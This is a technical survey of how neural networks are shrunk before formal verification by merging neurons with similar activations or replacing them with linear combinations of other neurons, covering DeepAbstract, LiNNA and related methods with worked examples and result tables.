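# Merging neurons with similar activations to verify neural networks

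## Background: verifying a neural network and shrinking it first

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Researchers want proofs for networks that steer cars or guide aircraft, where a single untested input can cause an accident, but these proofs take a lot of computation, and the amount rises steeply with the size of the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call verification an open problem after seven editions of an annual contest between the leading tools.

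One way to reduce the computation is to verify a smaller network instead. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi et al., 2020) proposed running sample inputs through a network, finding neurons that respond alike and merging them. The original network is the trained one being verified, and the abstract network is the smaller one produced by merging. A proof about the abstract network is useful only if it carries over to the original.

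### The network as a formula

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction through a sequence of layers. For example, a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, has an input layer of 784 pixel values and an output layer of ten scores, one per digit. The digit with the highest score is the network's answer. The layers between the input and output are the hidden layers. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function. The usual activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) = \max(0, h)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

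Number the layers from 1 to $L$. Let $\mathbf{z}^{(\ell)}$ be the vector of values in layer $\ell$, $W^{(\ell)}$ the matrix of weights from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell+1$, and $\mathbf{b}^{(\ell+1)}$ the biases of layer $\ell+1$. For an input $\mathbf{x}$ the network $D$ computes

$$\mathbf{z}^{(1)} = \mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{h}^{(\ell+1)} = W^{(\ell)}\mathbf{z}^{(\ell)} + \mathbf{b}^{(\ell+1)}, \qquad \mathbf{z}^{(\ell+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell+1)}),$$

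with ReLU acting on each component separately. The output layer skips the ReLU, so $D(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{h}^{(L)}$. The number $z_i^{(\ell)}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$. Column $i$ of $W^{(\ell)}$ holds that neuron's outgoing weights, and row $i$ of $W^{(\ell-1)}$ holds its incoming ones.

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) includes a small network that shows what the ReLUs do. It has one input, two hidden neurons with incoming weights 1 and −1, and one output that adds the first activation to twice the second. An input of 3 gives activations 3 and 0, so the output is 3. An input of −3 gives activations 0 and 3, so the output is 6. The graph of this function is two straight lines that meet at zero. The graphs of larger ReLU networks are also made of flat pieces, in many dimensions, joined at bends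 that the ReLUs create.

### What a verification query asks

A verification query consists of a network, an input region and a required property of the output. The input region is usually an infinite set, such as all images within a given distance of one image. Tools tend to search the region for a counterexample, which is an input whose output violates the property. If none exists, the property holds.

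In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

Most work on merging neurons concerns a different property, local robustness. Fix an image $\mathbf{x}$ that the network assigns to class $c$, and a tolerance $\delta$ for each pixel. The network is locally robust at $\mathbf{x}$ if

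$$D_c(\mathbf{x}') > D_j(\mathbf{x}') \quad \text{for all } j \neq c \text{ and all } \mathbf{x}' \in [\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\delta},\, \mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}].$$

In words, no change within the tolerance alters the label.

There are too many possible images to test one by one. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that even if each MNIST pixel could take only two values, there would be $2^{784}$ images to run. Searching for bad inputs cannot replace a proof either, because the search can miss them. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using an image of an eight with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1. A standard attack algorithm, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, found nothing that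 changed the label. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same tolerance that the network classifies as a two.

### Soundness, completeness and cost

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the network violates it, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 39 verification methods and found that designers usually have to give up soundness, completeness or a reasonable running time. Early tools were slow. Most later ones are incomplete, so they sometimes fail to certify a safe network.

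Researchers in the field are unwilling to give up soundness, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150. A method that is sound in theory may still be unsound as a program, because computers round numbers. For this reason, Singh and colleagues classify Reluplex as unsound for floating-point arithmetic.

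ReLUs make complete verification slow. On any one input, a ReLU is either active (it passes its value through) or inactive (it outputs zero). If the case is fixed for every ReLU, the network reduces to a linear formula and the query becomes a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. But $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ combinations of cases, which is about $10^{90}$ for the 300 ReLUs in each ACAS Xu network. Reluplex could handle these networks because it splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary, and in practice many ReLUs never had to be split.

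Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. Their argument also implies that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

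That corollary is a reason to remove neurons, but the benefit is limited. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification stays NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide, provided their depth can grow. Merging neurons within a layer makes a network narrower but leaves its depth unchanged. This reduces the number of ReLUs, and so the number of cases in practice, but does not move the general problem into an easier complexity class.

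### Bounding the neurons instead of splitting cases

Incomplete verifiers avoid the case splits by computing, for each neuron, a range that is certain to contain its value on every input in the region. The simplest such technique, interval bound propagation, starts with an interval for each input value and pushes the intervals through the network layer by layer. If the values of one layer lie within $\mathbf{r}$ of a midpoint $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, the weighted sums in the next layer lie within $|W|\mathbf{r}$ of $W\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{b}$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying ReLU to both ends of each interval then gives the intervals for that layer's outputs. According to Gowal and colleagues, the whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

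Here is the calculation for two neurons, with weights from an example by Singh and colleagues. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ both range over $[-1, 1]$, and the neurons compute

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

Each weighted sum has midpoint 0 and radius $1 + 1 = 2$, so it lies in $[-2, 2]$, and ReLU turns that into $[0, 2]$. If a neuron in the next layer computes $a + b$, its interval is $[0, 4]$.

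The interval is correct but too wide. For $a$ to equal 2, both inputs must be 1, and then $b$ is 0. The true maximum of $a + b$ is 2. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats $a$ and $b$ as independent, although both depend on the same two inputs. It is already too loose to prove a true requirement such as $a + b < 3.5$, and the excess tends to grow with every layer.

DeepPoly, the verifier of Singh and colleagues, bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of earlier neurons. It substitutes these bounds back to the inputs before putting in any numbers. In the example, the $x_2$ terms cancel and leave $a + b \le x_1 + 2$, so the interval shrinks to $[0, 3]$, which is enough for the proof. However, DeepPoly too is sound but not complete.

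This precision takes more computation as the network grows, so size matters for incomplete verifiers as well. For a network with $L$ layers of at most $n$ neurons, Singh and colleagues report that the work for one neuron is on the order of $n^2 L$. The total for all neurons is roughly $n^3 L^2$, so halving the width of every layer should cut the work to about an eighth.

The strongest current tools combine bounds with case splits. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, first propagates linear bounds through the network. Where the bounds are too loose to decide the query, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each case again, a method called branch and bound. Tighter bounds can reduce the number of splits. For example, if they show that a ReLU's input is positive across the whole region, that ReLU is always active and needs no second case.

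### Abstraction, and why neurons resist it

People have long verified programs and circuits by checking a smaller model instead. A program's state is a list of its variables' values, and the number of possible states soon becomes unmanageable. Abstraction builds a smaller model by grouping states together. The model allows everything the program can do and usually some things it cannot, so a requirement that holds for every run of the model also holds for every run of the program.

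The converse fails, because a system can meet a requirement that its model violates. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, illustrates this with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. The model merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The requirement is that the light always eventually turns red again. The real light meets it, but the model allows the run red, go, go, go, without end, because the step from green to yellow has become a step from "go" to itself. That run is a spurious counterexample, meaning that it violates the requirement in the model but does not exist in the original.

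In their paper, from 2000, Clarke and colleagues built an automatic loop around this problem:

1. Build an abstract model and check the requirement on it. If the requirement holds there, it holds for the original, and the work is done.
2. If the check yields a counterexample, try it on the original. If it is real there too, report it.
3. If it is spurious, split one of the lumped states so that this counterexample disappears, and check again.

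The third step is refinement. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 10,000 lines of code, which their earlier tools could not verify, the loop needed three refinements and found a subtle error.

The loop needs a sensible initial choice of what to group together, and for a program, this choice can be based on the conditions in the code. Clarke and colleagues give a small program in which $x$ and $y$ each take the values 0, 1 or 2, and the only conditions tested are $x = y$, $x < y$ and $y = 2$. No condition distinguishes the state (0, 0) from (1, 1), so the two can share an abstract state. Grouping all nine states this way gives five abstract states.

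A program state has named variables that one can keep or drop, but a neuron is a single number computed from other numbers, with no parts to inspect. Elboher and colleagues therefore classify neurons by the direction of their influence on the output. They first rewrite the network, which can make it up to four times its original size, so that each hidden neuron has outgoing weights of one sign and always pushes the output in the same direction. They can then merge neurons of the same type so that, for every input, the abstract network's output is at least as high as the original's. If the abstract network's output stays under a limit, the original's does too. Direction is a crude measure of similarity, though, because two neurons that both push the output up may otherwise have little in common.

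Ashok and colleagues instead compare neurons by their recorded activations. They reason that tasks such as reading traffic signs have a finite set of inputs on and around which the network must work well. They run these inputs through the network and list each neuron's activations. Neurons with similar lists become candidates for merging. The lists are easy to obtain for any network and reflect what the neurons compute on real data.

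*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) reserves the term "sound neural network reduction" for methods that remove neurons and also bound the largest error the removal can cause. Without such a bound, a smaller network cannot help prove anything about the original. Elboher and colleagues have an inequality that holds for every input by construction. Ashok and colleagues start from activations at finitely many points, while a robustness proof has to cover the infinitely many points of an input region. Similar activations at the sampled points do not by themselves guarantee similar activations across the region.

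## Grouping neurons by their activations and merging each group

DeepAbstract takes a trained network and a finite set of samples, and works through the hidden layers one at a time from input to output. In each layer, it groups neurons with similar activations on the samples, keeps one neuron per group and removes the rest. Ashok and colleagues merge neurons only within a layer, which keeps the analysis and the program simple.

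### Recording activations and forming groups

The samples that DeepAbstract runs through the network typically come from the training data, as Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, note. For samples $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_N$, the activation vector of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$ lists that neuron's output on each of them:

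$$\mathbf{a}_i^{(\ell)} = \big[\, z_i^{(\ell)}(\mathbf{x}_1), \dots, z_i^{(\ell)}(\mathbf{x}_N) \,\big].$$

With 1,000 samples, each neuron's activations form a point in 1,000-dimensional space. Two neurons count as similar if the Euclidean distance between their points is small.

Ashok and colleagues use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to find groups of nearby points. The user chooses the number of groups, $k$. The algorithm places $k$ centres among the points, then assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points (the centroid). It repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. The algorithm aims to minimise the total squared distance between the points and their centres. Ashok and colleagues chose k-means because it takes little compute and gives reasonable groups, and they present it as one option among several.

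Take a layer of three neurons and a sample set of three inputs, with these activation vectors:

$$\mathbf{a} = (1.0,\ 0,\ 2.0), \qquad \mathbf{b} = (1.1,\ 0,\ 1.9), \qquad \mathbf{c} = (0,\ 3,\ 0).$$

The distance between $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$, while $\mathbf{c}$ is about 3.7 from both. With $k = 2$, the best grouping puts the first two neurons together and leaves the third alone.

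### Merging a group

In each group, the neuron nearest the centroid stays as the representative. In the example, the centroid is halfway between neurons a and b, so either could stay. Suppose a does.

Merging b into a means deleting b, together with its incoming weights and its bias, and adding b's outgoing weights to a's. Neuron a keeps its own incoming weights and bias, so it still computes what it did before. For a group $C$ with representative $r$, the rule is

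$$\tilde{W}^{(\ell)}_{*,r} = \sum_{i \in C} W^{(\ell)}_{*,i},$$

where the tilde marks the abstract network and $W^{(\ell)}_{*,i}$ is the column of outgoing weights of neuron $i$.

Suppose the three neurons feed one neuron in the next layer with weights 2, 1 and −1, and that neuron has zero bias. Its weighted sum is $2a + b - c$ before the merge and $3a - c$ after it.

| Sample | Before the merge | After the merge | Change |
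|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 + 1.1 − 0 = 3.1 | 3.0 − 0 = 3.0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 + 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.0 + 1.9 − 0 = 5.9 | 6.0 − 0 = 6.0 | +0.1 |

On every sample, the change equals b's outgoing weight times the difference between the activations of a and b. Whether a merge is harmless therefore depends on the outgoing weight as well as the distance between activation vectors. If b's outgoing weight were 10, the same merge would shift the sum by as much as 1. The choice of representative also matters. Keeping b and deleting a would double the largest change to 0.2, because a's outgoing weight is 2. The k-means step does not use outgoing weights.

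DeepAbstract then moves to the next layer and reruns the samples through the reduced network. In the example, the next neuron's activation vector is now (3.0, 0, 6.0) instead of the original network's (3.1, 0, 5.9). The new groups therefore reflect the values that the reduced network computes, including the shifts from earlier merges.

### Identical neurons merge without loss, on the samples

If two neurons have exactly the same activation vector, merging them leaves the network's output on every sample unchanged. The proof takes a few lines. Let neurons $p$ and $q$ of layer $\ell$ satisfy $z_p = z_q$ on every sample. In the original network, neuron $i$ of the next layer receives

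$$h_i = b_i + w_{i,p}\, z_p + w_{i,q}\, z_q + \sum_{k \neq p,q} w_{i,k}\, z_k .$$

Replacing $z_q$ by the equal value $z_p$ gives

$$h_i = b_i + (w_{i,p} + w_{i,q})\, z_p + \sum_{k \neq p,q} w_{i,k}\, z_k ,$$

which is exactly what neuron $i$ receives after $q$ has gone and $p$ has taken over its outgoing weights. The earlier layers are untouched, so $z_p$ and the other $z_k$ are the same in both networks. The later layers are identical too and start from the same numbers, so they produce the same output. Repeating the argument covers groups of any size.

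Ashok and colleagues call this result a sanity check, and it holds only on the samples. The two neurons from the background section, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, show how it can fail elsewhere. If $x_2$ is zero in every sample, both neurons always output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ there, so their activation vectors are identical and merging them into the first changes nothing on the sample set. But a later neuron that added the two now computes $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. At the input (1, 1), this gives 4 instead of the original 2.

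### Choosing the number of groups

Each layer needs a value of $k$. A smaller $k$ gives a smaller network but merges neurons with less similar activations. Ashok and colleagues choose $k$ based on accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly. The user sets a minimum accuracy $\alpha$, and the algorithm searches for the smallest $k$ in each layer that keeps the abstract network's accuracy above $\alpha$.

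The search halves the range of possible group counts at each trial. For a layer of 100 neurons, it might try 50 groups first. If accuracy stays above the required minimum, it tries 25, and if not, 75. A layer of this size takes about seven trials, each of which clusters the neurons, merges each group and tests accuracy. The search then fixes the number of groups for that layer and continues with the next layer of the reduced network.

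Halving the range works reliably only if fewer groups always mean lower accuracy. Ashok and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable but acknowledge that it may fail, in which case the search can miss the best value. In their experiments, the search worked well enough to replace trying every possible $k$.

Ashok and colleagues search the hidden layers from first to last, which may not be the best order. They reason that a merge near the output does the least damage because its error passes through fewer layers. Since the same minimum accuracy applies to all layers, merges in the early layers can use up part of the permitted accuracy loss before the search reaches the later layers, which tolerate merging best.

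### How far MNIST networks shrink

Ashok and colleagues trained networks of several shapes on MNIST and allowed each to lose at most 1% accuracy on held-out test images. They write 6×100 for six hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The reduction rate is the share of hidden neurons removed, or $1 - m/n$ if $m$ of $n$ neurons remain. The last column of the table follows from the other figures.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Accuracy lost (%) | Reduction rate (%) | Neurons left |
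|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×100 | 300 | 0.40 | 15.5 | 254 |
| 4×100 | 400 | 0.41 | 15.5 | 338 |
| 5×100 | 500 | 0.21 | 21.2 | 394 |
| 6×50 | 300 | 0.10 | 5.7 | 283 |
| 6×100 | 600 | 0.10 | 13.3 | 520 |
| 6×200 | 1,200 | 0.10 | 30.2 | 838 |
| 6×300 | 1,800 | 0.20 | 39.9 | 1,082 |
| 6×1000 | 6,000 | 0.01 | 61.7 | 2,298 |

The reduction rate increases with the width of the layers. In six-layer networks, it rises from 5.7% at 50 neurons per layer to 61.7% at 1,000. Adding layers at a fixed width of 100 neurons has no clear effect. Ashok and colleagues suspect that each layer needs some minimum number of neurons, so wider layers have more neurons to spare.

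The high reduction rates depend as much on the original networks as on the method. After losing 61.7% of its neurons, the 6×1000 network still has about 2,300, more than the 6×300 network had before any merging. Much of what the procedure removed was surplus that a narrower network would never have had. None of the networks came near the permitted 1% loss, so the search may have missed smaller abstract networks within that limit.

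The layers nearest the output shrink most. In another experiment, Ashok and colleagues started with six-layer networks of 50 to 500 neurons per layer and merged neurons until accuracy fell to about 95%. Layers 4, 5 and 6 ended up with roughly 30 neurons each, whatever their original width. They suggest that the early layers extract the information needed to tell the digits apart, and the later layers only pass on a condensed version.

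Accuracy is a weak check for verification, however, because two networks can be equally accurate on test images and still disagree on individual images. Ashok and colleagues therefore also prove bounds on the error from merging, which a later section examines.

### Comparing weights instead of activations

Before DeepAbstract, Srinivas and Babu (2015) used the same merge rule in *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks* to compress networks rather than verify them. They compared neurons by their incoming weights, which requires no samples. Two neurons with equal incoming weights and biases compute the same function, so one can be removed if its outgoing weights are added to the other's.

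For neurons that are only nearly equal, they worked out how much one removal can change the result. Consider a network with one hidden layer and one output. Let $\mathbf{v}_p$ and $\mathbf{v}_q$ hold the incoming weights and biases of two hidden neurons, and let $w_q$ be the outgoing weight of neuron $q$. Merging $q$ into $p$ changes the output on input $\mathbf{x}$ by

$$|w_q|\,|z_p - z_q| \;\le\; |w_q|\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_p - \mathbf{v}_q \rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert ,$$

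where $\mathbf{x}$ includes an extra entry of 1 for the bias. The inequality holds because ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, and because a weighted sum cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. Srinivas and Babu remove the pair with the smallest $w_q^2\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_p - \mathbf{v}_q \rVert^2$ first. Their ranking thus includes the outgoing weight, which k-means on activations leaves out.

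Their experiments also show how much adding the outgoing weights matters. Removing 420 of the 500 neurons in one fully connected layer of a convolutional MNIST network lowered its accuracy from 99.06% to 98.35%. Deleting the same number of neurons by smallest weight left 96.50%, and deleting them at random left 91.37%. In a small spam classifier with 20 hidden neurons, the method failed completely when they deleted neurons without adding their outgoing weights to those of the neurons they kept.

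*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) defines a version that takes earlier merges into account. Two neurons may merge if they have the same bias and activation function and if, for each group in the previous layer, their incoming weights from that group have the same sum. Suppose two neurons in one layer always output the same value $v$. A neuron in the next layer that weights these outputs by 1 and 3 receives $4v$, and so does one that weights them by 2 and 2. These two next-layer neurons can also merge if their biases and activation functions match. The reduced network gives the same output as the original on every input. Few trained networks contain many exact matches, so Prabhakar also allows small differences in the biases and sums, and bounds the resulting deviation.

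Weights can therefore support guarantees for all inputs, but Ashok and colleagues consider incoming weights too local a criterion. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black in almost every image, so two neurons can have very different weights on those pixels and still respond alike to the digits. Comparing activations would merge these neurons, although comparing weights would not. The merge is harmless for classifying digits but may not be for a robustness proof, because the input region also contains images whose corner pixels are slightly grey.

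On MNIST networks reduced at equal rates, Chau and colleagues found that DeepAbstract preserved more accuracy than their implementation of Prabhakar's approximate method. They also tested their own tool, LiNNA, which replaces a neuron with a linear combination of others. LiNNA produced more accurate networks when it used activations than when it used weights. This is stronger evidence for using activations than the first comparison, because only the information the tool used changed. DeepAbstract was far slower, though, with median times of 187 to about 2,420 seconds per network, compared with one or two seconds for the method based on weights.

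Another way to compare neurons is by the range of values each one takes over the whole input region. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons with similar ranges and keeps the result sound by using an interval that covers all the values of the merged neurons.

### Two merging methods from 2026

Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, merge neurons for optimisation rather than verification. They embed trained networks in optimisation problems, such as designing an aviation fuel plant, and the solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that can be either active or inactive. They sample 20,000 points from the input domain for a function of two inputs and 200,000 for a process with seven.

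Two neurons must pass two tests before they merge. The first subtracts each activation vector's own average and requires the cosine of the angle between the results to be at least 0.99. The second requires the neurons to be on and off together, with a mismatch on at most 5% of the samples. (The printed formula for this second test counts samples on which both activations are at least zero. A ReLU's output always is, so the description in words is the better guide.)

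In the example above, subtracting the averages turns $\mathbf{a}$ into (0, −1, 1) and $\mathbf{b}$ into (0.1, −1, 0.9). Their cosine is about 0.996 and the two neurons are on for the same samples, so this method merges them too. The two measures give different results for a neuron with activations (10, 0, 20). These are ten times the activations of neuron a, so the cosine with $\mathbf{a}$ is exactly 1, but the Euclidean distance from $\mathbf{a}$ is about 20. Ashok and colleagues acknowledge that their distance misses such dependencies.

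Plate and colleagues merge a scaled match by multiplying the removed neuron's outgoing weights by a fitted factor, adding them to the representative's, and adjusting the next layer's biases for the remaining offset. In the example, the fit is $b \approx 0.98a + 0.02$, which misses b by 0.10, −0.02 and −0.08 on the three samples. These differences always sum to zero because the offset is chosen to make the averages match. The only error estimate that Plate and colleagues compute for a merge is the average of these signed differences, which is zero however large the individual differences are and so doesn't bound the error.

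Combining merging with a step that fixes nearly constant neurons as always on or always off cut solving time on the fuel problem by about 40% to 50%, with solutions within 1% of the reference. But some of the problems became impossible to solve. Plate and colleagues say the most likely cause is a network that predicts the shares of different hydrocarbons in a mixture. The shares must sum to one, and slight overestimates can make that impossible, even when the average error is small.

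In *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026) examine where activations are useful. They separate the choice of which neurons to group from the choice of what each group's representative should compute. Their networks have hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and use the sigmoid $\sigma(h) = 1/(1 + e^{-h})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

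To group neurons, they ran k-means on either activations from 10,000 training images or weights. To merge each group, they either averaged its weights or built a new neuron from its activations. To build the new neuron, they took a weighted average of the group's activations on each sample and applied the inverse of the sigmoid to find the weighted sum that would produce that average. They then fitted incoming weights and a bias to these sums by least squares. The new neuron's outgoing weights are the sum of the group's, as in DeepAbstract.

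The best combination on MNIST used weights to form the groups and activations to build each group's representative. When Kuniya and Ohkubo removed a large share of the neurons, grouping by weights was more accurate than grouping by activations. The pattern was the same on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, but the differences were smaller. They suggest that a neuron's activations on a sample contain only part of the information about it, while its weights contain all of it.

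Chau and colleagues found activations better, but the two studies compared different things. Prabhakar's method uses only incoming weights and biases, whereas Kuniya and Ohkubo included outgoing weights after preliminary tests showed that they helped. They may help because, as the worked example shows, the error from a merge depends on the outgoing weight as well as on the difference in activation. The studies also used different activation functions, and the least-squares step does not carry over to ReLU, which has no inverse because it sends every negative number to zero. Kuniya and Ohkubo's result is a good reason to try outgoing weights in DeepAbstract's grouping step, but it does not show that activations are the wrong choice for ReLU networks.

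Kuniya and Ohkubo judge their merged networks by test accuracy alone and, like Plate and colleagues, give no error bound. Either method could still help choose which neurons to merge before verification, but another method would have to provide the bound.

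## Replacing a neuron by a linear combination of others

DeepAbstract replaces each removed neuron with exactly one other neuron, so it works well only for neurons that have a near-copy in the same layer. Layers can contain other kinds of redundancy. Take three neurons with these activation vectors on a sample set of three inputs:

$$\mathbf{p} = (1,\ 0,\ 2), \qquad \mathbf{q} = (2,\ 0,\ 4), \qquad \mathbf{s} = (1,\ 1,\ 1).$$

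Neuron q always outputs twice as much as p. If q has an outgoing weight of 3, deleting q and adding 6 to p's outgoing weight changes nothing on the samples. K-means does not detect this because it compares only distances. The vectors $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ are $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ apart, while $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ apart. With $k = 2$, the best grouping puts p with s, and merging those two causes an avoidable error.

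The scaled merges of Plate and colleagues can handle a pair like p and q. But a neuron may also match a mixture of several others without being a multiple of any of them. Chau and colleagues give an example in the guide to their code, *LiNNA* (short for Linear Neural Network Abstraction):

$$\mathbf{u} = (3,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad \mathbf{v} = (1,\ 1,\ 1), \qquad \mathbf{y} = (5,\ 2,\ 3) = \mathbf{u} + 2\mathbf{v}.$$

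LiNNA keeps some of the neurons in each layer, called the basis, and approximates every other neuron by a weighted sum (a linear combination) of basis neurons. DeepAbstract's merge is the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0. A single basis neuron can help replace many removed neurons, so a layer should need fewer basis neurons than it would need representatives in DeepAbstract.

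### Choosing the basis

The ideal basis of a given size is the set of neurons whose weighted sums best approximate the activation vectors of the other neurons. Finding it is a version of column subset selection, which is NP-hard. Chau and colleagues therefore use two faster methods that may miss the best set.

The greedy method starts with every neuron in the basis. For each basis neuron in every layer, it calculates how well the layer's other basis neurons could reproduce the layer. It then removes the neuron whose absence causes the smallest error, and repeats this until it has removed the required number. Because each round compares all the layers, the method can remove more neurons from the layers with the most redundancy. DeepAbstract's search finishes each layer before starting the next, so it doesn't compare layers in this way.

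Within a layer, the variance method keeps the neurons whose activations vary most over the samples. Chau and colleagues assume that a neuron carries more information if its output varies more. The variance method is much quicker than the greedy method because it calculates the variances only once, while the greedy method must evaluate all the candidates again after each removal.

However, the variance method ranks each neuron separately, so it can keep two neurons that duplicate each other. For p, q and s, the squared deviations from the average add up to 2, 8 and 0. When keeping two neurons, the method therefore keeps p and q and removes s. The best approximation of $\mathbf{s}$ is then $0.6\,\mathbf{p} = (0.6, 0, 1.2)$, which is wrong by 1 on the second sample. The greedy method would instead remove p or q, with no error.

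Neuron s also has a constant output on the samples. One could delete it without causing any error on those samples by adding its output, multiplied by its outgoing weights, to the biases of the next layer. LiNNA cannot do this because its weighted sums have no constant term.

### Finding the coefficients

Let the columns of a matrix $A$ be the activation vectors of the basis neurons, and let $\mathbf{a}_i$ be the activation vector of a removed neuron $i$. LiNNA's preferred method, orthogonal projection, computes the coefficients as

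$$\boldsymbol{\alpha}_i = (A^{\mathsf T} A)^{-1} A^{\mathsf T} \mathbf{a}_i .$$

$A\boldsymbol{\alpha}_i$ is the weighted sum of the basis vectors that is closest to $\mathbf{a}_i$ in Euclidean distance. The formula works only if no basis vector is a weighted sum of the others. If one is, LiNNA can replace its neuron as well.

For the example from the guide, the columns of $A$ are $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, and the calculation recovers the exact coefficients:

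$$A^{\mathsf T} A = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 4 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{y} = \begin{pmatrix} 18 \\ 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\alpha} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Exact matches almost never occur in trained networks. Suppose the third neuron's last activation is 4 instead of 3, so that $\mathbf{y} = (5, 2, 4)$. Projection now gives coefficients of about 0.93 and 2.43, and the weighted sum differs from the three activations by 0.21, 0.43 and 0.64.

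The other method, linear programming, minimises the sum of the absolute errors. Here it gives the coefficients 1 and 2, which match the first two samples exactly and miss the third by 1. The total error is smaller than with projection (1 instead of 1.29), but the largest single error is greater.

Neither method minimises the largest error, although LiNNA's error bound depends on it. In this example, a different linear program could find coefficients of 1 and 2.5, which would reduce the largest error to 0.5.

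### Updating the outgoing weights

LiNNA deletes a removed neuron and shares out its outgoing weights among the basis neurons in proportion to the coefficients. If $B$ is the basis of layer $\ell$ and $I$ is the set of removed neurons, the new outgoing weights of a basis neuron $j$ are

$$\tilde{W}^{(\ell)}_{*,j} = W^{(\ell)}_{*,j} + \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_{i,j}\, W^{(\ell)}_{*,i} .$$

In the exact example, $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{u} + 2\mathbf{v}$, suppose a neuron in the next layer gives the three neurons weights of 2, 1 and 4. When LiNNA removes the third neuron, it changes the weights of the first two to $2 + 1 \cdot 4 = 6$ and $1 + 2 \cdot 4 = 9$. On the first sample, the weighted sum is $2 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 5 = 27$ before the removal and $6 \cdot 3 + 9 \cdot 1 = 27$ after it. LiNNA also records what it adds to each weight, so it can restore a neuron later.

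Researchers had already used the same arithmetic to compress networks. *Diversity Networks* (2015) selects a varied set of neurons at random, then uses least squares to adjust their outgoing weights to compensate for the neurons it removes. *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks* (2021) uses an interpolative decomposition, which selects a subset of a matrix's columns and, at the same time, finds the coefficients for approximating the whole matrix from them.

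The 2021 paper also explains why these methods keep existing neurons. A singular value decomposition would approximate the activations better with the same number of vectors. But those vectors are mixtures of many neurons' activations, and there is no clear way to build a small set of neurons that would output them after the activation function. *STAT* (2024) extends interpolative decomposition to transformers, the type of network behind language models, and removes attention heads as well as neurons.

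### Run time and accuracy

Chau and colleagues timed each method on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons and averaged the times over a range of reduction rates. The table includes DeepAbstract and their own implementation of Prabhakar's approximate bisimulation, which compares neurons by their weights.

| Method | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Bisimulation | 1.1 |
| LiNNA, variance and projection | 1.5 |
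| LiNNA, variance and linear programming | 16.5 |
| LiNNA, greedy and projection | 47 |
| DeepAbstract | 183 |
| LiNNA, greedy and linear programming | 5,130 |

(The main text of the paper gives 2 seconds for the variance method with linear programming, but the detailed results give a mean of 16.5 and a minimum of 2.4.)

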